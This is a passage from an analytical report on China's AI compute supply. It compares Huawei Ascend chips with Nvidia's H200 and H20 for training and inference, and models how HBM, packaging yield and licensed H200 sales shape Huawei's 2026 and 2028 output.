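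Meituan reports that the run finished without having to go back to an earlier saved copy, which is an advance on DeepSeek's attempt a year before. Cunningham estimates that the final run would have taken about 33 days, but Meituan has not disclosed the actual duration, the utilisation or the failure rate. LongCat therefore shows that such a run is possible, but not how efficient it was. The model was good but not at the frontier. The Decoder reported that it beat GPT-5.5 on two software engineering tests and trailed it on several tests of other skills.

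DeepSeek's V4, released in April, is harder to classify. DeepSeek optimised it for Ascend, and Reuters reported that some of the training ran on Ascend chips, but neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has said which stage of it. Cunningham reports a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's allocation was about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. That would be enough for much of its post-training and inference. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

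Cunningham estimates that the final training run for a model like Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146, and about five days on the same number of Nvidia GB300s. These figures are cautious, because the 950DTs would finish in 19 days if they ran at 30% of their FP8 peak with no lost time. Since 50,000 chips is less than a sixth of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, supply would not prevent a Chinese developer from doing such a run on Huawei's chips alone if Huawei let one customer have that many.

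### Huawei's larger systems

Huawei connects very many chips to offset their weaker performance. Chips that split a model between them must constantly exchange partial results, so both companies build groups of chips with especially fast connections. Nvidia's NVL72 fits its 72 chips into one rack, while the 910Cs in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 fill 12 racks, and its switches take up four more.

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculate in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the full CloudMatrix system has almost twice the 16-bit compute of Nvidia's NVL72 and 3.6 times the memory, but draws 4.1 times the power. It also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light. Nvidia announced a similar design for 256 H100s in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Patel, Nishball and Xie think the extra power matters less in China, which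 has plenty of electricity but too few chips.

The Shenzhen team's measurements suggest that the design partly works. Sending tokens to the right experts, which is often a bottleneck in mixture-of-experts models, took only 8% of the chips' time on CloudMatrix, and the team credits the fast connections. The chips spent most of their communication time combining results across groups of chips and passing work from one stage of the model to the next.

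The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is meant to link 8,192 of the 950 chips. Huawei scheduled it for the last quarter of 2026. One SuperPoD would have the peak compute of about 4,100 H200s, so 24 SuperPoDs would match the 100,000 H200s in the example.

It is uncertain how well Huawei's 8,192-chip system will perform. In an NVL72 or a CloudMatrix, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot build such a network for 8,192 chips, so it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Huawei's advertised bandwidth, about 1 TB/s in each direction, is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Two distant chips may communicate much more slowly because they share links with other chips.

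To judge the system, buyers would need to know how much data can pass between two distant chips, and between the two halves of the system when all the chips are sending. Huawei publishes neither figure. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that these systems make up for its weaker chips.

The advantage over the H200 in training may also be smaller than the sizes suggest. Standard H200 servers link only eight chips at full speed, but industry experts told IFP that most training does not need large groups, because developers can divide the work to keep the heaviest traffic inside a server. The experts expected some loss only in clusters of well over 100,000 chips.

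### What training on older chips costs

IFP estimated that an H200 cluster would cost about 50% more than a B300 cluster of equal FP8 performance. The estimate assumes that servers account for 71% of the cost of the B300 cluster, networking for 19% and energy for 10%. An eight-chip B300 server provides 36 PFLOPS, rents for $41.24 an hour and draws up to 15.1 kilowatts. An H200 server provides 16 PFLOPS, rents for $22.58 and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. The buyer therefore needs 2.25 H200 servers for each B300 server:

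- Servers: 0.71 × 2.25 × 22.58 ÷ 41.24 = 0.87
- Networking: 0.19 × 2.25 = 0.43
- Energy: 0.10 × 2.25 × 10.2 ÷ 15.1 = 0.15

These add up to 1.45 times the cost of the B300 cluster. IFP's full model also adds layers of switches as clusters grow, which probably explains the rest. More than half of the premium comes from networking, because a cluster with more chips needs more cables and switches.

IFP made the estimate before the US government announced its 25% charge. If the charge raised the price Chinese buyers pay for their servers by the full 25%, the premium would rise to about two-thirds.

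Training in FP4 would change the result far more. FP4 makes a B300 server three times as fast but doesn't speed up an H200 server, so the buyer would need 6.75 H200 servers for each B300 server. IFP estimates that the H200 cluster would then deliver about 20% of the B300 cluster's performance per dollar. When IFP wrote, Nvidia's researchers had tried FP4 training on a model with only 12 billion parameters, and the experts IFP consulted considered it an open question whether developers could make full use of FP4 in training.

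Chinese buyers cannot legally get B300s, so Ascend is the more relevant alternative for them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about $79,000 each. The equivalent cost at New Carlisle, a large site that Amazon built for Anthropic, is $50,000. An H200 cluster that costs 50% more than the best American hardware could still be a bargain in China.

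The H20 adds little to training, which depends mainly on arithmetic speed. Matching 100,000 H200s would take almost 670,000 H20s and the networking to connect them. At $11,500 each, H20s cost about $77,000 per H100-equivalent, nearly three times what Nvidia was asking for the H200. A company that already owns H20s can still train on them, and 100,000 would be enough for a model like Kimi K3, but it would usually do better to use them for inference.

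### One large run or many small ones

National totals in H100-equivalents don't show who holds the chips. All the chips in a training run work on the same model and have to combine their results after every step, so they need fast connections and normally sit at one site. Ten companies with 10,000 chips each can each train a medium-sized model, but they would have to pool their hardware to train one ten times as large, and there are no reports that China's internet companies plan to do so.

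ByteDance and Tencent have each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland. In 90 days, that many chips could do 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or 6% of Grok 4's training compute. They could complete a run the size of Kimi K3's in about 70 days, so even these small deliveries matter by current Chinese standards. If Beijing admitted 200,000 chips and divided them equally among the ten approved buyers, each could do about 12% of Grok 4's compute in 90 days. If two companies split them equally instead, each would have 100,000, as in the first example.

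The 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong could in principle do 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days if they ran as a single cluster, nearly four times the total used to train Grok 4. Even if Beijing let them in, the limit of 100,000 chips per buyer would keep any one company to a sixth of that.

McGuire warned that three million H200s could be used in a much more concentrated way. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had split them equally, each company could have put its 750,000 chips in one data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

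China's large Ascend sites are well short of that. Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, close to the computing power of the 100,000 910Cs in the earlier example, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Horinger currently has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger also mixes 910Bs with 910Cs, and Huawei may be renting much of it to cloud customers, so one developer probably couldn't use the whole site to train one model.

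Scattered chips are still useful for most of a developer's work. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and Cunningham suggests a fifth or less for a model like Kimi K3. The rest goes to experiments, generating data and trying out designs. Much of this can run on small separate clusters, including clusters of different Chinese chips that could not easily work together on one model. A company with 100,000 H200s that followed OpenAI's pattern would use about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations a year on final runs, less than half of what the 90-day example assumes.

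## What the chips would add to inference

A trained model handles a request in two stages. In prefill it reads the prompt, and in decode it writes the answer one token at a time. During prefill the chip loads each parameter from memory once and applies it to thousands of tokens together, so speed depends mostly on processing power. During decode the chip reloads the parameters for every new token and does very little arithmetic with each byte, so speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth. Data centre planners use the same simplification. *Analytical Power-Aware Provisioning for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated AI Inference* (2026), for example, calculates prefill capacity from compute and decode capacity from bandwidth.

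H100-equivalents are therefore a fair guide to prefill but a poor one to decode.

### A limit on decode speed

For a single user, the chip cannot produce tokens faster than it can read the model:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and uses all of them for every token, a chip must read 70 GB from memory to generate each token for one user. An H200 can read 4.8 TB/s, so it can generate at most 69 tokens per second. The limit is 57 for an H20, 48 for an H100 and 23 for a 950PR. Arithmetic speed hardly matters here. At two operations per parameter, even the H20 could do the calculations for about 2,100 tokens per second, so one user would occupy less than 3% of its arithmetic circuits.

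Providers reduce this waste by batching, or serving many users at once, so that one pass through the parameters yields a token for every user in the batch. With 30 users, the H20 could generate up to 1,700 tokens per second in total, and each user would still get 57. Adding users raises total output until the chip's arithmetic circuits are fully used, at about 37 users on the H20 and about 206 on the H200. Total output can then reach 2,100 tokens per second on the H20 and 14,100 on the H200. The H200 is therefore 1.2 times as fast as the H20 in small batches and 6.7 times as fast in very large ones.

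Memory often limits the batch size before arithmetic does. For each request, the chip keeps a KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, and rereads it for every new one. Users can share the model's parameters but generally not these caches. Liu considers a DeepSeek-style model with 671 billion parameters on 16 H20s, with about 8,000 tokens of context per request. In one common layout, every chip holds a full copy of the caches, and memory runs out at about 70 requests, well before arithmetic becomes the limit. A layout that divides the caches among the chips has room for 644 requests, but Liu's figures imply that arithmetic becomes the limit at about 390. So the H20 is a good decode chip at most realistic loads, but not at the largest batches.

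### Counting supply by bandwidth

Dividing a chip's memory bandwidth by the H100's 3.35 TB/s gives its value in a second unit, the H100-bandwidth-equivalent. One million H20s equal about 1.2 million H100s by bandwidth and 0.15 million by processing power.

| Supply | Chips | By processing power (millions) | By bandwidth (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s that China received in 2024 and 2025 | 1.4 million | 0.21 | 1.67 |
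| H200s on the mainland by November 2026, high estimate | 90,000 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Huawei 2026: 950PR | 750,000 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huawei 2026: 950DT | 320,000 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Huawei 2026: 910C | 430,000 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Huawei 2026: total | 1.5 million | 0.88 | 1.15 |

Measuring by bandwidth instead of processing power multiplies the H20's weight by eight, the H200's by 1.4 and Huawei's 2026 output by 1.3, so the choice of measure matters much only for the H20. The H20s that China received over two years equal a quarter of Huawei's 2026 output by processing power, but almost one and a half times that output by bandwidth.

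Huawei also compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on processing power. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 provide 0.3 million H100-bandwidth-equivalents, or 1.4% of Nvidia's output, compared with about 0.5% by processing power. These estimates imply that Nvidia's output is roughly 20 million H100-bandwidth-equivalents, so Huawei's full 2026 mix would be close to 6% of Nvidia's bandwidth, compared with 3.8% of its processing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM to provide 2.8 million H100-bandwidth-equivalents in 2028, or 3.2% of Nvidia's total.

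The ranking by bandwidth per dollar changes too. At $11,500, an H20 provides about 0.35 GB/s per dollar. An H200 at $27,000 provides 0.18, and a 950DT at Huawei's September price of about $37,000 provides 0.11. Epoch AI had the 950DT level with Nvidia's B300, at 0.2 each, but it assumed the 950DT would cost $20,000.

Adding up bandwidth is also flawed, because it counts the 950PR toward decode capacity even though Huawei doesn't intend the chip for decode. Without the 950PR, Huawei's 2026 total is 0.79 million.

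### The division of work between the 950PR and the 950DT

Providers commonly run the two stages on separate groups of chips, which *ASAP* (2026), a paper on prefill systems, calls standard practice. One group reads the prompt and sends the KV cache to the other, which writes the answer. Huawei designed the 950PR, which has slower memory, to read the prompt and the 950DT to write the answer. A 950PR needs about 625 operations per byte read from memory to keep its circuits busy, and a long prompt easily supplies them. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose this split to save its scarce HBM for decode.

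Simulations support putting the better memory in the writing stage. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) modelled a service that could use Nvidia's A100 and the newer H100, and found it cheapest to read prompts on A100s and write responses on H100s. Separating the stages cut costs by 35% to 46%. However, users waited longer for the first token because the KV cache had to move between chips, and the split was unworkable when that token had to appear within a tenth of a second.

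A Chinese chip can also process the prompt (prefill) while an Nvidia chip generates the output (decode). *Demystifying the Design Space and Best Practices for Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (2026) describes a commercial deployment of the Chinese model GLM-5.1 that uses MetaX's C600 for prefill and Nvidia Hopper chips for decode. Output quality stayed close to the official reference. A provider with many Huawei 950PRs might similarly pair them with H20s or H200s. The licensed Nvidia chips would then make Huawei's chips more useful instead of replacing them.

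Such pairings matter because the 950DT is the chip Huawei is most likely to fall short on. If Huawei made none of the 240,000 that depend on Chinese HBM, its 2026 output would fall by 14% in processing power but by 25% in bandwidth. The 950PR is a weak substitute because it decodes at 40% of the 950DT's speed. Replacing the bandwidth of all 320,000 planned 950DTs would take 800,000 extra 950PRs, more than Huawei reportedly aimed to make in the whole year. Providers would have to rely on 910Cs and their existing Nvidia chips, or accept slower answers. The 950DT is also needed for training, which a report cited by TrendForce describes as the chip's main purpose.

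### Measured results

Huawei's best published decode result fits the bandwidth count fairly well. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports 2,400 tokens per second for each 910C running a DeepSeek model. Zuo and colleagues give 1,850 for DeepSeek's own deployment on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same memory bandwidth. The 910C should be about 4% slower than the H800 judging by bandwidth, and about a quarter slower judging by processing power. The comparison favors Huawei because its figure is a peak speed, measured after all the prompts had been read, while DeepSeek's comes from a live service. Bandwidth was not the only limit on the 910C, since communication between chips took about 36% of the time.

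Each user in Huawei's test received 20 tokens per second. Industry experts told IFP that commercial services for leading mixture-of-experts models typically deliver 70 to more than 200. Huawei could speed up the answers by using smaller batches, but each chip would then produce fewer tokens in total.

The public evidence for the 950PR is thinner. domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race* cites Reuters as saying that the chip significantly outperforms the H20 but trails the H200. The lead over the H20 is plausible for prefill, where the 950PR has 3.4 times the H20's FP8 speed. The H20 should be much faster in decode with small batches because it has 2.5 times the 950PR's memory bandwidth.

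Teams without Huawei's engineers have a harder time. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) describes running DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a version that also reads images on 16 Ascend 910 devices. Deploying both took twelve patches to the software that connects a popular open-source inference program to Ascend. Yu also had to turn off several features that would have raised throughput, because they produced errors. Hardware faults under sustained load sometimes crashed the service. After the patches, the image model's benchmark scores matched or beat the reference. Several of the faults came from an unusual combination of features, so a simpler, text-only service might need less work.

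Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, take a much more favourable view and call Huawei's software ecosystem mature. They cite DeepSeek's release on September 30 of Ascend versions of its main software libraries, and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's platform by 2027 or 2028. Yu's study, from July, predates that release. The libraries should help other developers, though few have engineers as good at this kind of work as DeepSeek's.

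### Nvidia's claim of a thirtyfold advantage

Nvidia has advertised its GB200, a Blackwell product, as 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference. If that held in general, the H200s on offer to China would be nearly worthless next to American hardware. IFP breaks the figure into three parts:

- Number format accounts for a factor of 2. Nvidia ran the GB200 in FP4 and the H200 in FP8. An H200 can get most of the same gain in decode by storing the model in 4 bits.
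- Networking accounts for a factor of 3.5 to 6. Nvidia's test split a very large model across many chips and demanded quick answers. The GB200 links 72 chips at full speed and the H200 only eight.
- Price accounts for a factor of 2.5, because the claim compares single chips and the H200 is cheaper.

The GB200's advantage per dollar is 30 ÷ (2 × 3.5 × 2.5), or 1.7 times, with the lower networking factor, and it disappears with the higher one. For typical commercial use of large mixture-of-experts models on ordinary H200 servers, IFP's experts put the GB200's advantage at 2.5 to 5 times. Together, these estimates give IFP's overall range of one (no advantage) to five times.

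The bottom of that range looks optimistic for China. The factor of 3.5 assumes that buyers can link H200s in much larger groups, a capability that Nvidia once advertised but no longer seems to sell. The factor of 6 applies when each user gets about four tokens per second, which is fine for overnight jobs but too slow for a chatbot. The price factor may also be too large. In IFP's own data, a B200 server rents for only 1.6 times as much as an H200 server, which would raise the factor of 1.7 to 2.7, though the GB200's larger systems may cost more.

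Liu's 2026 calculations for the H20, which uses the same kind of eight-chip server, also suggest a networking penalty. With 64 requests on two servers, each user could get at most 32 to 51 tokens per second, depending on how much of the communication the system can overlap with other work. Sparse attention, which reads only part of the KV cache, raises the range to 43–78. Most of these speeds are below what IFP's experts consider normal.

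In newer SemiAnalysis benchmarks cited by Epoch AI, the GB300, the GB200's successor, produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one software package and 9,228 with another, both at about 35 tokens per second for each user. This nearly fivefold difference on identical hardware is as wide as IFP's whole range, so any single ratio between Blackwell and the H200 depends heavily on the software used in the test. For a commercial chatbot or coding tool, a ratio of 2.5 to 5 still seems the most reasonable estimate. At that ratio, serving a large model on H200s is expensive by American standards, but Chinese companies cannot legally buy Blackwell chips.

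### Signs of shortage in China

The clearest evidence of a chip shortage is that Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions in July 2026, within days of releasing Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that demand had nearly reached the limits of its capacity. Many users also found the model noticeably slower than its American rivals. A company with spare chips would have little reason to turn away paying customers.

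DeepSeek had a similar problem in April. It charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for the smaller V4-Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*, a Reuters story carried by ARY News. That month Fortune (2026) reported that other Chinese developers were raising prices and withdrawing unlimited subscriptions. DeepSeek then announced it would double its rates at peak hours from mid-July, according to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026). Further price increases followed elsewhere in August, according to Chen's *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (2026).

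But prices have also fallen, sometimes at the same companies. DeepSeek had said V4-Pro would become cheaper once Huawei's 950 systems arrived in volume in the second half of the year, but it made a 75% price cut permanent in May. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports cuts of up to 99% by Chinese laboratories over six months. As The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) explains, companies can raise prices to ration scarce computing power or cut them to win market share. More efficient models also reduce the cost of each token. Falling prices are therefore weak evidence against a shortage, and rising prices are only moderately good evidence of one.

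Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) reports that in October Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro cost developers about a third less per token than K3, while subscribers complained that they were reaching their usage limits after a few complex tasks. One developer compared the old and new 699-yuan monthly plans and found that the old one provided 1.94 times as much usage. This was a single test of 49 requests, but it is consistent with Moonshot rationing its heaviest users.

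Some Chinese chips are idle. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes this to incompatible software and poor scheduling, and finds that most of the idle capacity is in weaker chips. In November a Shanghai data-centre executive made the same point in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, and said surplus and shortage existed at the same time. The national total in either unit therefore overstates what a company like Moonshot can use. H200s would relieve the shortage more directly than the same amount of compute in older chips.

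Demand is growing faster than any estimate of supply. Huxiu puts Chinese use at about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, almost four times the level of December 2025. Converting this into a number of chips is hard because the result depends on how many of those tokens are output. If a tenth were output from models like the one in Huawei's test, generating them would take about 240,000 910Cs, each running at 2,400 tokens per second around the clock. But in the GLM-5.1 deployment, output was under 1% of the total, which would take fewer than 20,000. In both cases, processing the prompts and meeting peak demand would take additional chips.

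### Agents and reinforcement learning

AI agents account for much of this growth. An agent works through a long task by calling the model repeatedly, and each call includes the instructions, files and earlier steps. Huxiu reports that one complex task can use several million tokens. Most of these tokens repeat earlier calls, so providers keep the KV cache from the previous call and skip the prefill for them. DeepSeek therefore charges $0.003 per million repeated input tokens for V4.1-Flash outside peak hours, compared with $0.15 for new ones (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*).

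Caching saves arithmetic but takes up memory. At the 70 KB per token that Liu assumes, a single request with a million-token context would fill 70 GB, most of an H20's memory. Developers are designing newer models, including V4.1-Flash, to use fewer resources for long contexts. Even so, agents probably shift demand towards chips with large, fast memory, which favours the H20, the H200 and the 950DT over the 950PR.

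Inference is also part of training. In reinforcement learning, the developer has a model attempt many problems, scores the attempts and adjusts the parameters so that successful approaches become more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference, mostly decode. At Huawei's measured rate, 10,000 910Cs would need almost five days to generate 10 trillion tokens of attempts.

The attempts don't depend on one another, so separate clusters can generate them as long as each periodically receives the updated parameters. The H20 is therefore more useful for training than its processing power suggests. It adds little to pre-training, but a company could generate attempts on H20s at several sites and keep its H200s or 910Cs for updating the model.

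A developer that is short of inference chips has to trade off serving customers against developing its next model. According to Huxiu, Moonshot's research and its service to customers compete for the same hardware. IFP expects inference capacity to matter more if AI systems do more of the research themselves, because it would then limit how many of those systems a laboratory could run.

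## How the comparison changes with yield, packaging, memory and sales

Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents depends on several numbers that nobody outside the company knows, such as its packaging yield and how much foreign memory it had left. Even large errors in some of these numbers could leave the total about the same, but errors in others could change it by a sixth or more.

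### A combined model of logic, memory and packaging

Huawei needs both logic dies and memory to finish a chip, so its output depends on whichever is scarcer:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

The calculation below, which is not a published estimate, applies this formula to each Ascend chip using Epoch AI's memory supply figures and 80% packaging yield. It assumes that SMIC makes 20,000 logic wafers a month for Huawei's AI chips, a third of the capacity that Patel and colleagues expected for 2026. It divides these wafers among the chips in proportion to how many each requires, and uses the die yields from the earlier wafer example, 18% for the 910C and 35% for the 950.

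| 2026 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 950PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good logic dies | 2.0 million | 1.5 million | 3.5 million |
| Packages the logic allows, at two dies each | 1.0 million | 750,000 | 1.7 million |
| HBM stacks | 4.3 million | 1.6 million | none needed |
| HBM stacks per chip | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Packages the HBM allows | 537,500 | 400,000 | no limit |
| Finished chips | 430,000 | 320,000 | 750,000 (reported target) |

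For the 910C and the 950DT, memory runs out when Huawei has used only a little over half of the logic dies it could get. If SMIC doubled its die yield, Huawei would have dies for 2 million 910C packages but still only enough memory for 537,500. The better yield would cut the number of wafers needed for all three chips from about 10,700 a month to 5,400, but it would not increase output of the 910C or 950DT. With HBM for every die, the number of 910Cs that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026 would have been more than 16 times as high.

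Lower die yields could make logic dies, instead of HBM, the limit on Huawei's production. At 20,000 wafers a month, this would happen if the yield of the small phone die used as a reference fell from 70% to about 60%, because the 910C's yield would then drop to 8% and the 950's to 22%. Huawei may have had enough logic dies left over from 2025 for about 370,000 chips. If it used them in 910Cs, the phone die's yield could fall below 50% before logic dies ran short. Epoch AI assumes that HBM remains the limit through 2028, and notes that its figures for Chinese HBM would become upper bounds if packaging or logic dies ran short first.

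The 950PR is different because it probably doesn't use HBM. If Huawei put all the spare wafers in this example into 950PRs, it could finish another 2.2 million of them, and its total would rise to about 2 million H100-equivalents. It would need four times as much of the slower memory, enough packaging capacity, and buyers for 3 million chips that suit only part of the work of running a model. Die yield could therefore matter a great deal if Huawei decided to build mostly chips without HBM, though nobody has reported such a plan.

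### H200 sales compared with Huawei's output

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the comparison takes only a division:

| H200s | What the number represents | Relative to Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | The October quarter's licensed revenue at $27,000 a chip | 10% |
| 200,000 | The most Beijing was reportedly considering in July | 23% |
| 600,000 | The stock reportedly held in Hong Kong | 68% |
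| 1 million | The most that ten buyers could purchase at 100,000 each | 1.1 times |
| 3 million | McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3.4 times |

Only the chips in the first row are known to have been sold, and some of those may not have reached the mainland.

Measuring by memory bandwidth changes these ratios very little. By that measure, 90,000 H200s equal 11% of Huawei's output and 600,000 equal 75%. The number format matters more. If Huawei's 950s run in FP4 and the H200s in FP8, Huawei's output rises to the equivalent of 1.4 million H200s, and the two shares fall to 6% and 42%. Three million H200s would still provide about twice as much compute as Huawei's output.

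### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed. The last column compares the new total with the 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong.

| Change | Huawei's 2026 output (H100-equivalents) | Difference | 600,000 H200s relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 880,000 | – | 68% |
| No 950PRs | 501,000 | −43% | 120% |
| No delay before Chinese HBM reaches finished chips | 1,244,000 | +41% | 48% |
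| No smuggled HBM in 2025 or 2026 | 721,000 | −18% | 83% |
| Packaging yield of 70% | 743,000 | −16% | 81% |
| Packaging yield of 90% | 1,018,000 | +16% | 59% |
| No Chinese HBM | 759,000 | −14% | 79% |
| Twice as much Chinese HBM | 1,002,000 | +14% | 60% |
| Huawei got 70% of the foreign stockpile, not 80% | 778,000 | −12% | 77% |
| Huawei got 90% of the foreign stockpile | 983,000 | +12% | 61% |
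| Every 950DT has 144 GB instead of 96 GB | 826,000 | −6% | 73% |
| Twice the die yield | 880,000 | 0 | 68% |

The number of 950PRs matters most. Huawei was already mass-producing the chip in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a total of zero is unrealistic and only tests the model. But even if Huawei made only half of the 750,000 it reportedly aimed for, its output would fall by 22%, more than it would from removing all smuggled memory.

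The row without a delay drops Epoch AI's two timing assumptions, which quadruples the supply of Chinese HBM. This is now extremely unlikely, since Downing found no Chinese manufacturer making HBM in volume in late November. The same evidence makes the row with no Chinese HBM more realistic than the row that doubles it.

Assuming that no HBM is smuggled is probably too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues believed in June 2026 that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3 from foreign manufacturers, partly through offices and partner companies in third countries. But they thought the worldwide shortage made those manufacturers less willing to risk breaking US rules for Chinese customers.

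### Why the stockpile estimate is so sensitive

Packaging yield has a large effect mainly because of the foreign HBM stockpile. With the other inputs unchanged, yields of 70%, 80% and 90% leave enough memory for about 150,000, 280,000 and 410,000 910Cs. The earlier stockpile calculation reduces to one line:

910Cs left = (13 million × Huawei's share × packaging yield − 6.08 million) ÷ 8

China's whole stockpile is 13 million stacks, and the chips Huawei had finished by the end of 2025 contain 6.08 million. With a share and a packaging yield of 80% each, the stockpile could supply 8.32 million stacks in finished chips. Subtracting the 6.08 million leaves 2.24 million, about a quarter of that total. A 1% error in the total changes the remainder by 3.7%, and a 27% drop would eliminate it. The total would fall that far if the packaging yield had been about 58%, which is low but not impossible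 for a company having trouble joining two dies.

Cutting Huawei's share of the stockpile to 70% leaves about 150,000 910Cs, the same as cutting the packaging yield to 70%, because the formula multiplies the two together. If both were 70%, about 36,000 would be left.

Most of this sensitivity comes from past production. If the packaging yield was 80% through 2025 and then rose to 90%, Huawei would still have started 2026 with 2.8 million stacks, and the improvement would raise the number of 910Cs it could make that year only from 280,000 to 315,000. If the yield was already 90% in 2025, Huawei would have wasted fewer stacks and could make 364,000 910Cs in 2026 even at a yield of 80%. Much of the table's range therefore reflects outsiders' uncertainty about the 2025 yield, and better packaging today helps Huawei less than the table suggests.

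The number of chips Huawei made in 2025 also affects how many it could make in 2026. Each finished 910C uses eight stacks of memory, so each one Huawei did not make in 2025 leaves enough for one more in 2026. Bernstein's count for 2025, 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C, would leave memory for 175,000 more 910Cs than Epoch AI's count does. Huawei's compute would then be about 140,000 H100-equivalents lower in 2025 and about 140,000 higher in 2026 than under Epoch AI's count. The two-year total is therefore more reliable than the figure for either year, if Huawei used the memory it had.

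### Published ranges

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Its estimate for 2024 is 180,000, with an interval of 130,000 to 240,000. These intervals cover uncertainty about both the number of chips and their speed, since published ratings for the 910B vary widely. The 2025 interval still looks too narrow, because Bernstein's count comes to about 390,000 H100-equivalents, below the bottom of the range. The interval therefore depends on trusting SemiAnalysis's much higher count of 910Cs.

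For 2026, the top of Epoch AI's range is 6% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI has published its input sheet, so others can test the assumptions.

ChinaTalk published ranges for all the compute available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad. The ranges leave out H200 orders that were still pending.

| Source of compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
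| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk estimated the ranges for smuggling and rentals with simulations that repeatedly drew each uncertain input at random from a plausible range. The smuggling estimate is very sensitive to news. Reports of an alleged $2.6 billion scheme involving executives of Supermicro, an American server maker, raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute China's models need, also came to about 2.8 million. This is encouraging, but ChinaTalk expects its total to be right only within an order of magnitude.

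The range for smuggled chips alone spans 1.15 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026 and about 13 times the licensed H200 sales. Better figures for Huawei's packaging yield would therefore do little to narrow the estimate of China's total compute.

ChinaTalk's median estimates add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, excluding the rented chips. The 90,000 H200s would add 5% to that stock, and the 600,000 in Hong Kong would add a third.

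### What matters most in 2028

The ranking changes once the foreign stockpile is gone. The supply of new HBM then matters much more, and Huawei's share of the stockpile and its 2025 packaging losses no longer affect output. The table starts from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, rounded up from Epoch AI's estimate of just under 1 million made with Chinese HBM.

| Change | Huawei's 2028 output (millions of H100-equivalents) |
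|---|---|
| Smuggled HBM equals ten times the Chinese supply | 11 |
| Chips use 96 GB per H100-equivalent instead of about 288 GB | 3 |
| CXMT puts twice as many wafers into HBM | 2 |
| Huawei adds 750,000 chips without HBM, as fast as the 960 | 1.8 |
| No delay before Chinese HBM reaches finished chips | 1.7 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM is 55% or 75% instead of 65% | 0.9 or 1.1 |
| Packaging yield is 70% or 90% instead of 80% | 0.9 or 1.1 |

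Smuggling on the scale of the first row is implausible because it would cost too much. Among the realistic factors, the ones that could have the largest effect are how much HBM CXMT makes and how much compute Huawei gets from each gigabyte of it.

CXMT can increase supply by using more wafers or by wasting fewer dies. Reuters reported a yield of 20% to 30% for its HBM3E. Matching SK Hynix's 70% would give CXMT 2.3 to 3.5 times as much memory from the same wafers. The 2028 estimate already includes some of that gain, because Epoch AI assumes that yields improve by then.

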